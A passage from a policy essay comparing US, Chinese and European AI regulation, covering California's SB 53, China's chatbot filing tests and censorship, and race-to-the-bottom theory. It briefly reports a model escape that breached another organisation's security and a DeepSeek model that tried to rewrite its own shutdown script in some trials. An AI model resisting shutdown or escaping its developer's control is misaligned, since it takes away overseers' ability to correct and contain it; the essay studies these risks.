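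OpenAI had disclosed the escape itself. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

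An earlier dispute shows that a company's own rules may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in tests. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

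California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". If courts accept a developer's own reading of a vague framework, developers will have a reason to write vague ones. Illinois's audits could help because an outsider would examine the framework every year, whether or not anyone complained.

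*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know before anyone writes more detailed requirements. The paper also recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency office must produce an annual summary of reported incidents, though these summaries may contain very little because the law defines incidents so narrowly.

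Even so, the laws have probably had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that the main American developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Why these laws passed when others failed

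Visible harm to children explains the chatbot laws well. Legislators could name the victims and hear from their parents, and few politicians wanted to argue that competition with China required unsafe chatbots for teenagers. In his order against state AI laws, Trump also told his advisers to leave child-safety laws alone. But on the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban on minors using any companion chatbots. Both bills responded to the same deaths, so he must have treated them differently because of what they demanded. Harm to children also cannot explain the frontier laws, which legislators passed to address catastrophes that had not yet happened.

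Voters support AI safety rules, including some that failed. In three polls of Californians in the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute found that between 59% and 70% supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently in its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Support in the institute's polls rose in the weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Public opinion may help such bills pass a legislature, but it does not explain why Newsom rejected SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later.

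State governments also have less reason than the federal government to measure themselves against China, since they do not conduct foreign policy. In the model of relative gains, a state would have a low λ, the weight a government puts on its position relative to a rival. Opponents still made the China argument in California. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI wrote to him that Chinese companies would "benefit from patchwork regulations" that slowed their American competitors. It also warned that California could fall behind other states. Pho reports that eight members of Congress from California had intervened against SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom cared about his state's AI industry, and his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for innovation.

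Exempting small firms made the laws easier to defend. Colorado's original AI law covered many ordinary businesses, which pressed for changes until the state replaced it. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of its duties. But a high threshold, $100 million in training costs, did not save SB 1047, which imposed demanding duties. Newsom criticised the bill for concentrating on the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

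Support from developers fits the frontier laws better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave that bill only cautious support after amendments, but it endorsed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's bill, which passed the state House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, all Republican (Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*). OpenAI also backed California's 2026 bills on AI auditors and on children's use of companion chatbots (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

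The developers had reason to change sides because the new bills were less burdensome and the three states' nearly identical rules resolved their complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed the state laws as "reverse federalism", in which states prepare the way for a national standard (Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Keeping out smaller competitors, which is sometimes why large companies support regulation, is a weak motive here because the revenue threshold exempts those competitors from the most burdensome duties.

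Industry support is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI legislation to pass. Large technology companies backed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but it failed. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947 despite opposition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The law stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom had vetoed a bill on the same subject in 2025. Labour unions sponsored the new bill. They were well organised and gained from the rule, so they could offset business opposition.

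The frontier laws probably passed mainly because they impose little burden on companies. In the model, a rule with a small domestic burden can survive even intense rivalry, and a company that already publishes a framework pays little extra to comply with SB 53. This would also explain why the laws lost the duties that could have stopped a release but kept the duties to publish. Industry support then seems to be partly a result of removing those stricter duties, although Illinois kept its audits and still won the support of the two leading developers.

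Britain's AI bill, which was also short and narrow, is a useful test of this explanation. Ministers never introduced it, reportedly because they feared losing American investment and facing tariffs. Illinois does not negotiate tariffs with Washington, so keeping the cost to developers modest may be enough for a state law to pass. A national government also has to consider how a powerful ally might respond.

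## China's strict state-security controls and promotion of AI

In China, a chatbot must pass a government review before a company can offer it to the public. That is more than Illinois requires and more than British ministers have proposed to Parliament. Reviewers look mainly at what the chatbot writes, including about the Communist Party. But the government also subsidises computing power, urges industries to adopt AI, and exempts research from the review.

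### How a chatbot gets approved

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other central agencies issued rules for generative AI on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider to assess its service's security and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Officials read this phrase broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

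A company must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The company first tests the service itself or hires a laboratory to do so. The provincial office then reviews the results and tries out the service, and the central CAC makes the final decision. A business that only connects to a model someone else has filed can register with its local office instead. Although it is called filing, the procedure works like licensing because companies cannot lawfully launch such a service without completing it.

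Companies have had a national standard for the tests since November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when reviewing companies' filings, so a company that ignores it risks rejection.

| What the company checks | Minimum in the standard |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | No source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
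| Filtered training data | 96% acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 98% in an automated check |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, with weekly updates |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000, with monthly updates |
| The model's answers | 90% of a sample free of every listed risk |
| Refusals | 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer |

The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The next nine concern discrimination, five cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven cover the rights of individuals, including privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.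 Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 test questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The 500 questions that the model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

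Under the 90% threshold, a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk, and a copyright violation counts the same as a call to terrorism. The CAC also requires providers to monitor what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal material.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the national total at 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. Another 497 services completed national filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The CAC names the services it approves but not those it rejects, so the growth could reflect easier reviews,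 better-prepared companies or simply more applicants.

### Rules added since 2023

Since September 2025, China has required providers to put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. The article covers support for algorithms, training data and computing power in the same sentence as ethics rules and risk monitoring, and gives AI developers no specific new duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

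Rules for human-like companions followed on 15 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft, published in late December 2025, took Chinese regulation well beyond its early focus on controlling content. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version bars providers from offering virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking.

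A provider of companion chatbots must send the provincial regulator a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the provider has filed it. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but officials can also order a company to stop the service. Just Security recommended that the United States learn from the Chinese rules and treat emotional dependency as a risk for adults as well as children. Most of these rules concern safety, and they go further than California's law on companion chatbots. But the rules also ban companions from spreading "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that discredit the party.

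The CAC has enforced its rules on a large scale. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The number of products is more than six times the number of services and applications filed or registered by October, so it is likely that many small products had never been filed or registered. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and new industry-specific rules.

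### Protecting the party

The political items on the list protect the ruling party from what Chinese citizens might learn and do. For example, the CAC stops chatbots from describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These items are neither safety rules, which protect the public, nor security rules, which guard against a hostile state or other adversary.

Chinese officials would call this security. In the national security doctrine that Xi Jinping announced in 2014, "political security", which includes the party's hold on power, is the foundation of all other kinds. Applying Baldwin's questions shows the difficulty with that label, since the security at stake is the party's and the threat comes partly from the people the state is supposed to protect. Officials often blame hostile foreign forces for dissent, which would make censorship a defence against foreign influence, but they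 apply the same bans to criticism that begins in China.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the confusion. The chatbot standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET mostly chose "safety" in its translation because the document deals more with accidents than with sabotage.

The party's control of information is easier to understand as a third kind of protection, regime protection, because the CAC would have reason to keep it even if China had no foreign rival and the banned answers harmed no user. Some bans serve more than one purpose. A ban on promoting terrorism, for example, protects the public in any country. Because one procedure covers all 31 risks, the number of approved chatbots does not measure how well China protects users.

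Regime protection also explains why competition has not removed the political tests. The tests require time and engineering work from Chinese developers but do not burden American companies, which mostly do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. In the model of relative gains, rivalry should therefore count against the tests. But the party both receives the benefit, B, and decides whether to require the tests, so B can be large enough to outweigh both the burden on developers and the effect of rivalry.

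### Promotion and concessions to companies

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors, including an "AI plus transport" plan that seven agencies issued in September 2025 (Han Kun, 2026).

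Several levels of government fund AI in China. A national AI investment fund set up in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power in July 2025, and some poorer provinces with cheap electricity cut the power bills of data centres that use Chinese chips. Cities also compete for AI companies. In July 2026 alone, Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote the AI industry, and Wuhan proposed support for AI agents and devices.

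Local officials advertise their results in the review. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) lists more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total, among the city's achievements. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's regulators had begun advising companies one-on-one, which cut the average filing time to two months. A city that wants the most approved models has a reason to help applicants pass, though the central CAC can refuse them.

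The central agencies made a larger concession when they finished the generative-AI rules. The April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final text requires only "effective measures" to improve it. The agencies also dropped specific fines and a requirement to retrain a model within three months of a reported violation. The final version excludes research and internal use (Han Kun, 2023). A bank can therefore give its employees an AI assistant, and a laboratory can train a model of any size, without filing under these rules as long as the public has no access.

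The companion rules changed in a similar way. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, the final version is much narrower than the draft and excludes customer service bots and productivity tools. It still covers services that form lasting emotional relationships with users, which were the reason for the rules.

Officials have also supported developers who publish their model weights. The AI Plus programme backs open-source communities, and Chinese companies have used open weights to win customers abroad. Publishing weights makes the political controls harder to maintain because anyone can modify the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek's own chatbot refused, then published the retrained model. Beijing has continued to support open weights, so it evidently cares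 more about what people in mainland China can read than about what modified Chinese models produce elsewhere.

### Controls on what leaves China, and what enters

**Data.** Laws passed in 2021 require companies to undergo a security assessment before sending "important data" or large amounts of personal information abroad. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the rules after businesses complained. Most companies can now export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment or a standard contract, and they need an assessment only above one million people. The thresholds for sensitive information are lower. These controls protect individuals' privacy as well as state secrets, so they are partly safety rules.

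**Technology and minerals.** China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports in August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It extended licensing to seven rare-earth elements in April 2025, soon after President Trump announced new tariffs. In October it announced controls on some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. It suspended those rules a month later in a trade truce.

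The October rules worked much like the American controls on foreign-made chips, because each government used its hold on one stage of production to control sales between other countries. Chinese mining companies lose some sales, but foreign manufacturers may have no other supplier. So d is large compared with c, at least until other countries open their own mines and refineries.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and in April the planning agency prohibited the deal. Beijing could therefore block the sale of a company that had moved its headquarters abroad. The decision kept know-how from an American company, but it also gave Chinese founders and their investors reason to fear that they could not sell a successful business.

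In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, but the company denied building any. Reuters later reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips if construction was still at an early stage. In January 2026, as the US government moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Chinese customs officers at first refused the chips, but the Chinese government then approved purchases by a few large companies.

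China's refusal of Nvidia's chips reduces Nvidia's revenue, but it also deprives Chinese developers of better hardware than they can buy at home. The policy therefore makes more sense as support for Chinese chipmakers than as a way to improve China's AI models in the short term. Such support is already an aim of the 2023 generative-AI rules, in which Article 6 encourages domestic innovation in chips and the use of "safe and reliable" ones. The exceptions for large companies suggest that officials do not want self-sufficiency to hold back their leading developers too much.

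The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The Financial Times reported that two founders of Manus could not leave China during the review of the company's sale. Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and Beijing has published no general rule. These restrictions limit scientific exchange, as does American visa policy, which pushes some Chinese scientists out of the United States.

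### Does China regulate frontier dangers?

China has many binding rules for chatbots but few for the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models. The filing standard requires developers to look for software vulnerabilities and backdoors. But its list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI, or a model escaping human control, though a catch-all item on illegal content would cover some requests for such help. The exemption for internal use also leaves out models that the public has not yet used, even though such a model could escape its developer's control.

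Officials discuss these dangers openly. In September, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. It includes a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and its preface warns that models are beginning to improve themselves. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. But the framework is guidance with no penalties, and its opening principles make innovation and development the "first priority".

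Testing is the weaker part of China's controls. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC, told state media that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' guardrails and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark, in development by July 2026, whose stated concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A model could do well on both and still be able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

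China has no single national AI law, but binding rules may follow. The planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government also plans safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports that gives no date for the standards. The promised law may not come, since the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024 but never sent one to the legislature.

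For now, much depends on the developers. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it sorts models into three levels for each risk:

| Level | The model's abilities in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the relevant safety tests |
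| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best models available through controlled services | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters used in its hosted service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. It also approves hosted services and open weights separately. The research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

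One weakness of the levels is that DeepSeek measures its models mainly against what others have released, so a new model can fall from L2 to L1 because a competitor has published something stronger. One more model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available, but if every developer reasoned this way, each careless release would relax the requirements for the next one. DeepSeek also enforces the levels itself, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. In California, by contrast, the attorney general can sue a large developer that ignores its own framework.

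### Are China and the United States converging?

Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that China and the United States are partly converging. In both, local governments experiment with AI policy, and technology companies act as regulators alongside officials. China's chatbot standard supports the point about companies, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft it alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. American developers write the safety frameworks that state laws then require them to follow, and several are drafting a scale for measuring jailbreaks.

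The American and Chinese approaches have become more alike in some respects since Wu wrote. Washington now reviews certain models before release, and in June 2026 it used export controls to block two of them. It has kept its testing framework secret, whereas China has published its standard. Both governments subsidise or promote their AI industries, restrict what leaves the country and worry about foreign chips or models at home. Neither has a comprehensive national AI law, and both rely heavily on voluntary action by developers to address catastrophic risks.

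Others see a difference in kind between China and the United States. Wu cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who argues that China uses AI to advance its "authoritarian model of governance" against a dysfunctional democracy. Wu considers this "battle of values" too simple because it leaves out private companies, which hold great power over people's digital lives in the United States. The criticism is fair, but it concerns who makes and applies the rules, and two governments can still use the same methods for different purposes.

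The clearest difference from the United States is that China's AI rules protect the regime. The nearest American equivalent is a July 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological dogmas". The order puts political pressure on developers, but it covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell models with any political slant to other customers. In China, the political tests apply to every chatbot that requires a filing.

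Companies and citizens also have different ways to resist AI rules in the United States and China. xAI sued Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws, and Protect Democracy sued to see the federal testing framework. Chinese companies can lobby the agencies and have won concessions on accuracy, internal use and the scope of the companion rules. They have not won any on criticism of the party, and Chinese courts are unlikely to strike down the rules against such criticism.

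Chinese and US policies have therefore converged most in their controls on foreigners and their treatment of frontier risks, and least in what citizens may read. China has recently been stricter than the United States on ordinary consumer protection at the national level. It adopted countrywide rules on AI companions, while only some US states regulate them.

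## Does the pattern fit a race to the bottom?

The United States, the European Union and Britain all dropped or delayed AI safety rules in 2025 and 2026, and competition or investment featured among the reasons each time. This looks like a race to the bottom, but the theory depends on four premises:

- Companies, or the advantage they bring, can move between jurisdictions.
- Strict rules drive them away.
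- Governments respond to one another's rules.
- Standards therefore fall step by step.

Britain's lack of an AI bill fits the premises of a race to the bottom fairly well. In most other cases at least one premise doesn't hold, and the theory cannot explain why export controls became stricter.

### Delaware and Revesz's objection

The theory of a race to the bottom comes from company law. An American company can register in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law governs disputes between its directors and shareholders. William Cary argued in 1974 that because managers choose the state, states compete to please them by weakening protections for shareholders, which he called a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that the competition gives shareholders the law they want, because investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies (Ahdieh 2012 retells the debate).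 This textbook example may itself be unusual, since the Yale law professor Roberta Romano points out that other federal systems of company law have no equivalent of Delaware.

Lawyers then applied the theory to pollution. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes the supposed race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. In this example with invented numbers, the first number in each pair is state A's payoff and the second is state B's:

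| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A therefore chooses lax rules whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

Revesz doubts that the payoffs usually look like this. States competing for factories are selling the right to locate within their borders, and competition between sellers is normally good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which capital moves freely, workers stay put and pollution does not cross borders. Capital raises wages, so a stricter standard lowers them by driving some capital away. Suppose a stricter standard gives each resident cleaner air worth $50 a year but lowers their wages by $40. The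 state adopts it even though some factories leave. If the wage loss were $60, the state would keep the lax standard, and its residents would be better off.

Whether competition weakens standards depends partly on who has market power. Replying to his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) accepts that a firm with market power can extract a standard that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. Both kinds of market power exist in AI, since only a few companies build frontier models, and few of them want to give up the European market, which gives the EU power over them. Revesz also expects that if a central government fixes one standard, local governments will compete over something else, such as taxes. China fits this prediction well. The central internet regulator sets the tests for chatbots, and cities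 compete by offering computing vouchers, cheap electricity and help with filing.

Adler (2013) argues that competition between states improves policy provided they cannot shift the harm from their choices onto others. AI does not meet this condition either, because a model released under one country's lax rules can help an attacker anywhere. Low safety standards could therefore do great harm even if no government had lowered them to attract a company, just as a state may tolerate tall chimneys because the smoke lands on its neighbour.

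### Do developers leave?

Developers have often threatened to leave. OpenAI warned in May 2023 that it might pull out of the EU, but it stayed in Europe and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites OpenAI's threat and a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But the founders also had trouble finding capital and skilled staff.

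Moving a headquarters would achieve little anyway. A company can choose Delaware's company law by registering there, but it can't avoid the EU's AI Act by moving to Dubai if it still sells in Europe. Even giving up European customers might not be enough, because the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

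The GovAI study attributed delayed and withheld releases to Europe's data protection rules, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). This supports the premise that strict rules drive products away, but these rules protect privacy and are older than the AI Act. Europe's most abrupt loss of access came in June 2026, when an American security rule led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported reactions there calling the shutdown a "wake-up call".

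Inside the EU, companies may find it easier to choose a lenient regulator. Member states must set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies compare national practices and apply where these suit them best. If that happens, it would closely resemble Delaware, because a company could change its supervisor without losing customers.

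The clearest case of AI business moving to avoid a strict rule involved export controls. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips rented them in data centres in Malaysia and other countries. In November 2026 Washington extended its export controls to those data centres. In a race to the bottom, it would have loosened the controls to win the sales back.

### Did one government's loosening follow another's?

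| Loosening | What came before | A response to laxer rules elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| China softens its draft rules on generative AI, July 2023 | A stricter draft in April | Possibly, since the United States had no comparable rules |
| President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | A Republican promise in July 2024 that did not mention China | Probably not |
| Britain delays its AI bill, 2025 | A new American policy, and fear of losing American investment | Probably |
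| The EU delays its high-risk rules, proposed November 2025 | Late technical standards, and American criticism | Partly |
| Colorado replaces its AI law, 2026 | Objections from local businesses, and a federal lawsuit | Possibly, to laxer rules in other states |

Britain is the closest match, but part of the pressure there was the threat of tariffs. A government that gives way to a tariff threat is bargaining with a stronger partner rather than competing with it for companies.

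American criticism of European rules also fits the theory poorly. A country that attracts companies with lax rules gains when its competitors stay strict, so by that logic Vice President Vance should have welcomed European regulation. He more likely objected because European law also binds American companies.

The timing fits the theory worst in the US-China rivalry, which American deregulators talk about most. Neither government was following the other toward weaker rules. While Washington was loosening its rules, Beijing began to require labels on AI-generated content in September 2025 and restricted AI companions in July 2026.

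### Is China lax enough to undercut anyone?

China began requiring security assessments for public chatbots in August 2023, whereas Biden's order never made a company wait for permission to release a model. Yet David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies with no consideration of whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". Abiri reports that Baidu's Ernie Bot waited roughly six months for its assessment, and that analysts in China feared the rules would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

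China is more lenient about catastrophic risks, and it exempts research and internal use from its chatbot rules. American laboratories are unlikely to move there to benefit, so this leniency could put them at a disadvantage only if Chinese developers improved their models sooner by doing less testing. That is a reasonable worry about a demanding bill like California's vetoed SB 1047, but a poor argument against a duty to report to the government, which was all that Biden's order imposed on most leading developers.

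### When large markets pull standards up

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of the Delaware effect in the 1990s and named it the California effect. A company that sells in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to make everything to that market's standard than make two versions. In an NPR interview that Arizona Public Radio (2022) republished, Vogel gave the example of German carmakers, who asked for stricter European emission rules in the 1970s. They already had to meet California's standards, so stricter rules at home cost them little extra.

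Researchers have found the California effect in some places and not others. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it for cars and car parts that developing countries export to countries with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states required industry to spend from 1977 to 1994 on reducing pollution and found "at best a minor role for California". The difference makes sense, because California's standards apply to cars made elsewhere and sold there, but not to factories in other states.

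AI models resemble cars in this respect. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, and a developer that has tested a model for European regulators can use the results elsewhere. The effect should be weaker for labels, age limits and other features that a developer can change country by country. A developer can also withhold a model from one market with little technical work.

American state laws on frontier models have become somewhat stricter. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, much as the German carmakers had supported European rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's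 Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that Europe had already written much of this into law. Companies that fear strict rules in one place may still want common rules, because a developer loses less by slowing down if its competitors have to slow down too.

New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation to California's level, so the states were converging, but on a level well below the strictest bills and well above having no law. In the EU, standards moved in both directions. A few weeks after it finished delaying the high-risk rules, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

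### Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri focuses more on what leaders believe about a race than on companies moving. Under the policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," officials give up safety rules now to win the race and expect to regulate later from a position of strength. Because each country does the same, all become more vulnerable. He argues that the policy rests on three false promises.

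The first is that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures, which end in early 2025, are good evidence that leads were short at the time, although gaps on a test also shrink when both models approach a perfect score. If Chinese developers caught up partly by distilling American models, as US agencies allege, better security might make a lead last longer.

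Deregulators also promise faster progress. Abiri answers that good regulation can speed companies up, and points to American drug approvals. The median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, partly by charging companies fees. He also cites Britain's sandbox for financial firms, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Both examples compare one form of regulation with another, so they show that good funding and clear procedures can make a regulator faster, but not that companies would be slower with no review at all. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

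Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation would reduce security, not increase it as its supporters promise, because it removes protections against AI-made disinformation, AI help with biological weapons and models that escape control. The argument is strongest for dangers that begin with a country's own developers, such as a laboratory losing control of a model. It is weaker for attacks that use a downloaded foreign model, since domestic safety rules do not bind that model's maker. Abiri's answer is international coordination, which he thinks is harder to achieve when people describe AI development as a race.

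Abiri's argument can be extended to explain the stricter security rules, although he mentions export controls mainly as something American officials support in place of global limits on AI, and as a policy that has failed to preserve a lead. Officials who give up safety for a lead have a reason to guard it, so they would restrict chips and protect model weights while cutting safety rules. This fits American policy in 2025 quite well, but it is no longer a race to the bottom, because the officials want to hold a rival back and are willing to lose business to do so.

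The extended argument also does not fully explain the events of 2026. President Trump delayed the order on pre-release testing because he feared for the American lead, as Abiri would expect, but he signed it twelve days later with a shorter period of government access. Officials had come to see some safety testing as part of security, which is close to what Abiri recommends.

### Two ways to repair the theory

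Perhaps governments in such a race follow a competitor in cutting duties on their own companies, but keep rules that mostly burden foreigners. The EU's choices fit this well. It delayed its high-risk rules, which would have burdened many European businesses, but kept its rules for general-purpose models, most of whose leading makers are American or Chinese. The exemption for American cloud companies in the remote-access rule also fits.

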